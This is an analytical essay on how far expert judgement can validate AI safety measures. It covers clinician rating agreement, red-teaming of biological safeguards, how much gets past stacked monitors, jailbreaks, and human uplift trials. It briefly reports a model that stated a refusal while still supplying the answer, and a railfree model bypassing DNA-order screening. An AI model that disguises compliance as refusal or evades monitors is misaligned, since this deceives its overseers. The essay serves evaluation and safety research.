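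When clinicians judged the same answer, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this "fair".

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further work that lets ChatGPT use short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much to include, and how long the model should use it. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in an internal evaluation of long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It doesn't report how often the clinicians agreed that a note was justified.

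### What 74% agreement means

Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, is less impressive than it sounds, because two clinicians who ignored the answers would also agree fairly often. If each called half the answers acceptable at random, they would agree on 50%. If each called 80% acceptable at random, they would agree on 68%, because both would approve 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

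Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With 74% agreement, kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.48 if the clinicians call half the answers acceptable, but only (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.19 if they call 80% acceptable. The table shows the same calculation for OpenAI's full range.

| Share each clinician calls acceptable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 74% | Kappa at 77% |
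|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The difference matters most for the answers that a safeguard should stop. In the case with a kappa of 0.19, each clinician objects to 20 of every 100 answers, but they share only seven of those objections. If a developer relied on one clinician's objections, the other clinician would agree with about a third of them. In the case with a kappa of 0.48, each clinician objects to 50 of every 100 answers, and they share 37 of those objections.

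OpenAI publishes neither kappa nor the share of answers its clinicians found acceptable. It chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so that share may have been closer to half than to 80%. This would put kappa towards the top of the table.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If two clinicians each approve 95% of the answers and disagree on only six in 100, kappa is 0.37. Developers should therefore publish how many answers both clinicians rejected, how many only one rejected, and how many neither did.

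*The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, a study of emergency care advice, shows that raters can like most answers without agreeing on which ones are better. Raters gave positive marks to between 65% and 79% of the answers, depending on which quality they were rating. But the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from the answers rather than the raters, was between −0.18 and 0.05.

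### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, investigated the reasons for such disagreements. They had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 answer invented messages about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. Three certified psychiatrists practised using the rubric together for 90 minutes, then rated all 360 answers separately without knowing which model had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, potential harm, and whether the model was clear about its limits.

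The intraclass correlation between the three psychiatrists' marks ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the marks raised it to 0.56 at most. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where their marks were on average 0.6 points from each answer's mean, compared with 0.46 points for ADHD.

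These distances are fairly small on a five-point scale, so the psychiatrists may have agreed more closely than "poor" suggests. Their overall averages were all between 3.6 and 4.2, and the intraclass correlation, like kappa, tends to be low when most answers are of similar quality. Even so, a developer that wants to train a model on the better of two answers needs experts who can agree on which is better.

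Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist and found three approaches. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was lenient if they found nothing. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the model can't know.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about how a model should make its limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for this because the model did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first gave a 4.

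Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from rival professional approaches rather than error. The evidence is strong on limits, because carelessness would not produce the same mark 332 times, but weaker on the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't distinguish a settled opinion from a passing one. It also had only one psychiatrist per approach, so it can't separate the effect of the approach from personal habit. The harm marks are hard to interpret because the paper first describes 5 as the best mark on every quality and later treats a high mark for harm as meaning more harm. The researchers present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for other panels to repeat it.

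### Picturing different users

Some of the disagreement may arise simply because raters imagine different people receiving the answer. One of the psychiatrists explained that raters have to imagine a recipient, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much this could matter, though their rater was an AI model, not a clinician. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered common questions about health and personal finance. People with professional experience in those fields invented users whose vulnerability varied with factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 scored each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again after reading the profile of one of the invented users.

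For the most vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). The pattern was the same for all three models in both fields. Kempermann and colleagues give the example of ordinary advice about getting in shape for a big event, which is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

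Real users often mention their circumstances, so the researchers also added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than when o3 scored the answers without a profile. Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than adding those ordinary users said they would share, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

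The size of the drop is uncertain because no expert checked o3's scores and a profile full of problems may have encouraged it to look for danger, but the direction is plausible. If clinicians respond the same way, one who pictures the runner could give an answer a 5 and another who pictures the teenager could give it a 3 without either making a mistake.

A developer can prevent this kind of disagreement by telling its raters who the user is. But the model often won't have this information, so the developer still has to decide how vulnerable a user to assume.

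### A rubric that most clinicians applied alike

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger agreement. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, trained with it beforehand, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.77, above the 0.70 the researchers had set as the minimum for reliable agreement.

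Clinicians had agreed much less on an earlier version of the test. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians matched one another in 36% to 48% of comparisons, depending on the question. In the later study, pairs of clinicians matched 83% of the time, based on the published counts. The new rubric probably explains much of the improvement, but the conversations and the clinicians also changed. The six later raters all worked for one mental health company, Spring Health, and may have shared its habits.

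The rubric helps because clinicians mostly use it to record what the chatbot did rather than to judge how good the answer was. For example, it settles the psychiatrists' dispute about limits by classifying a missing reminder that the user is talking to an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician who thinks such reminders are pointless can still record that one was missing.

High agreement then shows that clinicians can apply the rule consistently, but not that they think it is right. People without clinical expertise can also apply such rules consistently. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), non-specialist raters reached substantial agreement using criteria for psychosis that the researchers had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists.

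Even with their detailed form, Bentley and colleagues found that in 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other as having high potential for harm. The rubric may have caused some of these, because a single serious failing determines the rating. If one clinician notices that the chatbot never gave a crisis number and another doesn't, their ratings can end up at opposite ends of the scale. Rereading the conversation would settle that kind of disagreement.

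*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had ten clinicians review 30 simulated conversations with teenagers, with three clinicians on each. At least two of the three agreed in 612 of 658 cases, or 93%. This looks like even better agreement, but a case counts as agreement unless all three clinicians choose different categories, and most of the cases only concerned whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation at all.

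In the same study, deciding whether the criterion applied was easier than judging the chatbot's answer. An AI grader matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of all cases, but its chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.66 on the 58 cases where the criterion applied and it had to judge the answer.

### Which remedy suits which disagreement

Developers can respond to disagreement by clarifying the rubric, having the experts discuss their verdicts, bringing in a third rater, or keeping all the ratings instead of combining them. How well each remedy works depends on why the experts disagreed.

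| Remedy | Mistakes and unclear wording | Different assumptions about the user | Rival professional approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer rubric | Prevents many of them | Helps if it describes the user | Imposes one approach |
| Consensus rounds | Lets experts correct one another | Brings the assumptions into the open | May produce a compromise nobody believes in |
| Third rater | Usually settles the case | Adds another guess | Outvotes one approach |
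| Keeping every rating | Keeps the mistakes too | Shows which answers depend on the user | Preserves the dispute for someone to decide |

A clearer rubric is the natural first step because it prevents mistakes and makes the developer's choices visible. Clinicians who dislike the rule about reminders can then object to it directly, which is more useful than expressing their objection through 332 low marks.

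Consensus rounds, which SecureBio used for BioTIER, work well when one expert has noticed something the others missed. Jafari and colleagues doubt that such rounds can resolve disputes like the one about limits, because long discussions may only produce conformity and somebody would have to abandon a defensible professional view. They are probably right about that dispute, but their study didn't test whether discussion would have narrowed the other disagreements. If experts record their own ratings before the discussion, the developer can see how many changed their minds.

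A third rater, as in the AI Security Institute's harmful-advice classifier, is most useful when there is a correct answer. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians watched recorded psychiatric interviews and rated the patients' symptoms. When the researchers paired the clinicians' ratings in a simulation, the pairs disagreed 35.5% of the time. Having a board-certified clinician decide was more accurate than picking one of the two ratings at random, as measured against an expert panel's consensus.

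The results from Bentley and colleagues also suggest that seniority can help. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. If all three had been equally likely to disagree with the other two, the psychologist would have been outvoted in about 38 of the 113 cases that split two to one, but this happened in only seven. Many of the splits may therefore have been mistakes by a single counsellor or therapist, although the psychologists' approach may simply have been closer to the rubric's. Neither result helps when experts disagree because their approaches differ. A third psychiatrist could settle the argument about reminders only by taking a side, and a different psychiatrist might take the other side.

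Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and recording each rating with that approach. They object to averaging because it can turn a 4 and a 2 into a 3 that neither psychiatrist would defend. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that the model should be more cautious or that a person should review the case.

That is sensible for a few contested answers, but it can't be a general rule. A developer that blocked every answer to which any psychiatrist gave a 2 would have blocked at least 92% of the answers in their study. The model also has to give some response, so keeping every opinion only postpones the choice. Jafari and colleagues point out that the developer of a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in crisis, while the developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next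 user will be in crisis or just curious.

The same distinction applies to biology, though the amount of disagreement may be very different. Two virologists who disagree about whether a laboratory detail is already in the textbooks can look it up. If they agree that it is hard to find, they may still disagree about whether to withhold it from a thousand honest researchers to slow down one attacker, and more knowledge of virology won't settle that.

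## Whether measures that experts approve prevent harm

Even a measure that matches expert judgement perfectly reduces harm only if it withstands attack and withholds help that people can't easily get elsewhere. Developers often test how well their safeguards resist attack. Studies of how much the withheld help would have aided an attacker are rarer, because researchers have to compare what people can do with and without a model.

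### What the specialists found in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI published detailed test results for ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards in July 2025. Before releasing the product, it had asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to try to get dangerous help from it. All of them had tested OpenAI's models this way before. The version they attacked had its safety training and early versions of its filters.

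The testers sent in 179 submissions, each with one or more conversations. They considered 110 submissions unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model seemed needlessly cautious about harmless biology.

Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI reports that before the release it either fixed the problem or decided, after a manual review, that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many cases it resolved in each way. The specialists had found a leak in the cases OpenAI fixed, but they may have disagreed with the policy in the cases it allowed.

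Sixteen in 179 is 9%, but that isn't a failure rate, because the testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth submitting. The difference between 110 and 16 is more informative, because it means at least 94 submissions looked unsafe to a specialist but fell below OpenAI's threshold. The testers may have overrated some vague answers, or the rubric may have given too little weight to something they noticed. A second group of experts could find out which by reading those conversations without seeing the rubric.

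OpenAI also tested the layers separately. A topic classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a monitor, also a reasoning model, classifies the content under OpenAI's taxonomy and determines whether to block it.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Prompts from testers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% safe responses |
| Safety training | Difficult prompts that resemble real traffic | 96.9% safe responses |
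| Topic classifier | Conversations that resemble real traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Monitor | Hard cases that biology experts labelled | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

About a third of what the monitor flagged in the hard cases was acceptable. OpenAI chose this balance because it preferred blocking some safe uses to missing dangerous ones.

### How much gets through both layers

An unsafe answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the monitor misses it. The model responded unsafely to 12.1% of the specialists' prompts, and the monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous content in its own test. If these failures were independent, the share of prompts that got past both would be

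0.121 × 0.162 ≈ 0.020

or about 2%. The topic classifier can also miss a conversation, so that the monitor never examines it. Including its 4% miss rate raises the result to about 2.4%.

OpenAI doesn't publish a combined rate, and there are good reasons not to trust this one. Both layers depend on the same taxonomy, and a disguise that makes a request look harmless to the model may also make it look harmless to the monitor. The correct calculation is

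P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model has failed)

and OpenAI hasn't published the last term. The table shows how much it matters for 1,000 prompts like the specialists'.

| Share of the model's unsafe answers that the monitor misses | Unsafe answers that reach the user |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 16.2%, as under independence | 20 |
| Half | About 60 |
| All | 121 |

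OpenAI tested the two layers on different material, but even if it had used the same material, every row would be consistent with the published rates. The monitor's test included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor might do better on the specialists' prompts. The true figure could therefore be well below 2% or several times higher. OpenAI could find out by running the monitor on the unsafe answers to the specialists' prompts and reporting how many it caught.

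Even a true success rate of 2% would protect better against some attackers than others. Someone who needs a single answer and makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance, has an 87% chance of getting it. Someone who needs 20 answers would have to make about 1,000 attempts, which gives the developer many opportunities to notice. When OpenAI put two days of the testers' conversations through its enforcement process, its staff banned every tester who had been active. But an attacker who had found a universal jailbreak would no longer fail 98% of the time.

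### Pairing biologists with security testers

OpenAI said in June 2025 that most people who are good at breaking through a model's safeguards don't know enough biology to judge whether its answer is harmful, and that most biologists have little experience of breaking through them. OpenAI therefore has each group test different aspects of the system, and pairs them in teams for the most sophisticated attacks.

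Biologists and security testers can each produce misleading results when they work alone. A biologist who tries a few direct questions and gets refusals may conclude that the system is safe. A security tester who gets three pages of confident-sounding technical detail may report a serious leak even though the details are wrong or come from a textbook.

Developers can also combine biology expertise with jailbreaking skill without having the two experts work side by side. When the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the biology questions, and the Institute looked for ways to make the model answer them. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The Institute had an advantage over an ordinary attacker because it could read OpenAI's policy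 and the monitor's reasoning.

This arrangement saves time, since many security testers can use the same questions. But any gaps in the developer's threat model carry over to the questions, whereas a biologist working beside the tester can follow up on an unexpected answer and ask about something that isn't on the list.

The case for pairing rests on this reasoning, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of paired teams with testers who work separately. The testers with doctorates and the Institute don't provide that comparison either, because they had different access and goals.

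Security testers can also find weaknesses in how the layers fit together that a biologist might miss. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some but not all of the defences. In its account of the tests, OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. This dependence is another reason to doubt the 2% estimate.

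### How GPT-6 Astra resists attacks

OpenAI's later models resist known attacks much better than its earlier ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of attacks that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models, and ran them on each model without the surrounding filters.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol resisted | GPT-6 Astra resisted |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
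| Severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |

Nearly all of the prepared attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. It was bound to do badly, because OpenAI had the attacks written to defeat earlier models. The result is still instructive, because the model responded safely to 91.1% of dual-use biology prompts in OpenAI's other test, and an expert who had read only those answers would have had good reason to approve of it.

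Astra's scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because the attacks targeted its predecessors and OpenAI had trained Astra to withstand attacks of this kind. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so Astra did more than memorise its training examples. But a real attacker would adapt to Astra. OpenAI ran a harder test in which the attacker responded to the model's answers over several turns and could try repeatedly. A model passed only if it never gave unsafe help, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

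Four private organisations also attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new ways to get help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI then addressed them.

OpenAI has added a layer that monitors patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes, rather than only the text. If a pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while another model checks the content. Because this layer works differently, it may catch answers the others miss. However, the final check still relies on OpenAI's taxonomy and has the same gaps.

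OpenAI claims that in biology, refusals, blocks and bans create "meaningful friction" for an attacker who needs repeated help. Whether this friction prevents harm depends on how much the attacker needs the model.

### Novices with the safeguards switched on

OpenAI tried to measure this for ChatGPT agent. A contractor recruited people with a background in science or engineering but not biology, and OpenAI gave each participant two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. Participants could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, for the other.

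| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| A toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| A bacterial agent | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI tested whether the improvement was larger than a "large" effect it had defined in advance, and got *p*-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead whether the improvement was smaller than "large" would give *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the improvement was smaller than "large", rather than just a failure to show that it was larger.

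The test doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The published margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 in toxin scores, assuming no one was in more than one group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as safe, then test whether the result falls within that limit.

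OpenAI also cited the quiz as evidence that users are unlikely to extract dangerous information piece by piece. An hour is a short time to test that, since OpenAI's threat model assumes weeks or months of use.

A more basic problem is that nobody in the study used ChatGPT agent with its safeguards off. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the safeguards prevented a large improvement or the model couldn't have helped these people much anyway.

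### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A randomised trial with the filters off gives some idea of how much harm there was to prevent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial.

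The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

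The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

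Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

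The participants' difficulties help explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. Novices often couldn't spot these errors, though users who knew the field might have. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what careful laboratory work looks like. The models could describe the steps but couldn't watch a novice perform them and notice when something was about to go wrong.

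The trial gives a rough upper limit on how much mitigations can achieve, because a classifier can't take away more help than the model would have given. For these novices, that help was modest at most. But four successes in one group and five in the other are too few to show that classifiers are unnecessary. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

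The result is even less informative about skilled attackers, who could spot the models' mistakes and ask better questions. Anthropic judges in its *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) that Mythos 5, a more recent model, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. This doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns different people and a different model. If both are right, safeguards may prevent more harm by stopping trained biologists than by stopping novices, which would support the experts who added skilled attackers to OpenAI's threat model.

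### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at Scale Labs (the research arm of the data company Scale AI), SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave non-experts ten tasks, such as diagnosing problems in virology experiments and designing pieces of DNA. Some could only search the internet, while others could use several frontier models. Tasks took up to 13 hours.

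The participants with AI did better than the internet group on nearly every task, and better than trained experts on several. The exception was a virology task for which the researchers had supplied a key paper. This fits the idea that a model adds less when people already have the information.

Almost 90% of the participants also reported no meaningful barriers to getting dual-use information, even though the models had safeguards. If people without training in biology or in attacking models rarely notice the safeguards, a determined attacker is unlikely to be hindered much by them.

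That conclusion needs some caution because the 90% figure comes from participants' memories rather than a count of refusals. More importantly, the tasks came from benchmarks that measure knowledge of dual-use biology, and a developer's policy may deliberately allow many of the answers. For example, a safeguard should let a student troubleshoot a routine experiment. To determine how many answers were failures, experts would have to read the conversations and judge which ones a public model should have withheld.

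Scale Labs suggests that developers might have models give plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions, because users can easily recognise a refusal and work around it. Incorrect answers might waste an attacker's time, but they would seriously harm a vaccine researcher mistaken for an attacker. With false positive rates as high as those in the biology benchmarks, this approach would probably mislead many more scientists than attackers.

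The computer study and the laboratory trial are reasonably consistent. Models can supply a lot of knowledge that novices lack, but in 2025 most novices couldn't use it to complete laboratory work. A safeguard that withholds information therefore removes a real advantage, though that advantage may not decide whether an attack succeeds.

### The group missing from these trials

None of these studies directly measures what a safeguard prevents. A study that did would need at least three groups, and the hypothetical results below show how to interpret one.

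| Group | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and a model without safeguards | 30% |
| Internet and the same model with safeguards | 15% |

Here the model adds 20 percentage points and the safeguards remove 15 of them. The laboratory trial included the first two groups, while OpenAI's quiz and the computer study included the first and third. The three studies used different models, people and tasks, so nobody can combine their results into one estimate.

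Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red teaming usually stops when the model produces something harmful, so it doesn't show what a person could do with that output or could have done with a search engine. They propose comparing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. This would measure the danger well, but a developer that wants to know whether its safeguards work should test people working with the model twice, with the safeguards on and with them off.

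Trials of this kind have been rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It had compared groups of eight to ten people who drafted plans with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards.

Cost is part of the reason. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Few organisations could supervise three groups of that size, or 900 novices, in a laboratory for eight weeks. Trials that use computer tasks or measure partial progress need fewer people, but they provide less evidence about whether anyone could carry out an attack.

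Developers can also run automated tests, which need no participants, on a model with and without its safeguards. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work, they switch the conversation to the less capable Opus 4.8. The *Claude Fable 5* card reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, although the card also rates Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8. This comparison measures how much ability the safeguard removes for someone who asks openly. A skilled attacker who hides the purpose of the work might keep more of that ability.

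### Expert opinion and measured effects

Without such trials, developers rely on experts' opinions of what works. In a 2024 survey, for example, 76 experts gave their views on 27 mitigations. Such opinions can help a developer decide what to try first, but they are hard to check later because a rating of "effective" doesn't specify how much harm a measure should prevent or who would cause it.

Experts can also reach different conclusions about the same material depending on what they are asked. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which non-experts planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model's help and others with only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

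On one measure, the specialists sometimes rated model-assisted plans in all four fields as equal to an expert's instructions. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over plans written without the model only for radiological attacks. An expert who read only the model's answers might have recommended strict filters in every field. The comparison suggests that filters would have made the clearest difference for radiological attacks, although it doesn't rule out improvements in the other fields. The grades are also estimates, since nobody carried out the plans.

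The laboratory trial is a rare chance to check experts' predictions against results. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| Group | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27.0% | 5.2% |

The forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would succeed, but only four did, an error too large to be due to chance. The forecasters may have been less wrong about the relative benefit of AI. They expected it to make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

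The forecast concerned AI assistance rather than mitigations, but overestimating the danger also means overestimating how much harm a safeguard can prevent. If the forecast had been right, a filter that stopped every participant from using AI would have prevented about 12 successes in the AI group, but the trial provides no evidence that it would have prevented any.

Seven specialists came closer to predicting the trial's results. After trying a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests, they told OpenAI that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and good judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even people with some experience back by months. The trial's participants ran into both problems. The specialists' several hours of using the model may have helped, but their view was also easier to confirm because they gave a general description instead of a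 number.

The experts whom Hong and colleagues consulted also misjudged which tasks would be difficult. Cloning and virus production were harder than the experts' advice and the pilot tests had suggested. Cell culture was easier, and more than half of the internet group managed it, although people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Developers rely on the same kind of judgement when they build safeguards around the steps that experts think an attacker is likely to fail at.

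A trial can correct such a judgement, but the correction may become outdated. The models that participants used often failed at the sequence work that cloning required. But OpenAI reports that in SecureBio's tests that same summer, ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a related task, designing DNA fragments for assembly.

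## Who appoints the experts and what power they have

An expert's approval is weaker evidence when the developer chose the expert, set the questions and decided which answers to publish. A virologist can be an adviser who comments on the developer's plans, a contractor who labels or tests cases to the developer's design, or an independent assessor who chooses the method and publishes the results.

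### Advisers, contractors and independent assessors

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on designing proteins and DNA, it surveyed 20 independent experts and asked its own specialists what scores would be worrying. The experts influenced the thresholds, but OpenAI set them. An adviser's approval shows that someone who knows the field saw no serious fault in what the developer presented. Outsiders rarely see the comments a developer rejected, so they can't tell from the approval whether it followed the advice.

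For another test, OpenAI contracted scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then three questions about realistic mistakes in each. Twelve other experts answered the resulting 156 questions to provide a human baseline. The contractors could make sure that the questions were sound, but OpenAI had already decided that the test would be about troubleshooting. A contractor's approval is therefore weak evidence that a test covers the right cases, even when it is good evidence that the individual cases are sound.

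An independent assessor can look where the developer didn't and tell the public what turned up.

| Role | Who chooses the method | Who publishes | What approval is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Developer | Developer, if anyone | A specialist saw no serious fault in the plan |
| Contractor | Developer | Developer | The individual cases or labels are sound |
| Independent assessor | Assessor | Assessor | The measure passed tests that the developer didn't design |

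The same organisation can have more than one role. People from SecureBio helped refine OpenAI's biological threat model in 2025, OpenAI uses SecureBio's virology questions in its own tests, and SecureBio assesses OpenAI's models independently. If SecureBio's staff overlooked a route to harm as advisers, they may overlook it again as assessors. SecureBio reduces this risk by using its own policy instead of OpenAI's taxonomy.

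### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is a good example of independent assessment. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model from late in its development, including one it described as representative of the version it planned to launch. SecureBio also received a "railfree" version, which had not learned to refuse requests. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the assessment and suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it.

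On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model outscored every model SecureBio had tested before, and it outscored every human expert on all four. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. The railfree version also found a way past one commercial program that screens DNA orders, though the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safety training refused the task. SecureBio's own biologists then questioned the railfree model at length and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work but still needed a person's judgement.

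Most of this concerns capabilities. The pre-release tests were run with the filters off, so they couldn't have shown how well the finished product would withhold dangerous help. SecureBio ran BioTIER, its test of safeguards, only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of the prompts it should have refused, a much lower share than the best models.

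OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings in its system card of 9 July. The summary includes SecureBio's unflattering conclusion that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors". It leaves out the BioTIER result, perhaps because the result came too late. Readers could learn about the 66% because SecureBio publishes its own account. SecureBio explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that it does this to avoid having its findings taken out of context.

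An assessor who chooses the method can also notice problems that a standard score would not show. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes said it was refusing and then did part of the task. In one case it declined to recommend a tool for a dual-use purpose, but listed several suitable tools "in general" and named one that would have been a correct answer. A grader that looked only for a statement of refusal would have counted this as a success. SecureBio's staff found the same pattern in two sets of automated tasks and in their own conversations with the model.

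### The Forum's case for outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum supports this kind of work, within limits. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes three functions outsiders can serve. They can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision. They can make the evidence more robust by applying their own methods or attacking the safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's staff with expertise or extra labor.

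The Forum argues that a developer's own teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring specialist knowledge and question assumptions that insiders no longer notice. A conclusion deserves more confidence when both groups reach it by different methods. The Forum considers outside assessment most useful when a model is close to a dangerous capability threshold, when a mitigation is new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the developer lacks the expertise.

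This is a convincing argument for asking outsiders, but the Forum lets the developer decide when to ask them and how much to show them. It describes outside assessments as a complement to internal processes and company governance, not a replacement for them. It also acknowledges that outsiders who supplement a developer's staff help with the developer's own tests more than they evaluate safety claims. A company that hires ten biologists to write questions can truthfully report that it worked with outside experts, even if nobody outside has checked its conclusions.

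Suitable assessors are also scarce. The Forum reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill in drawing out what a model can do.

### Payment and confidentiality

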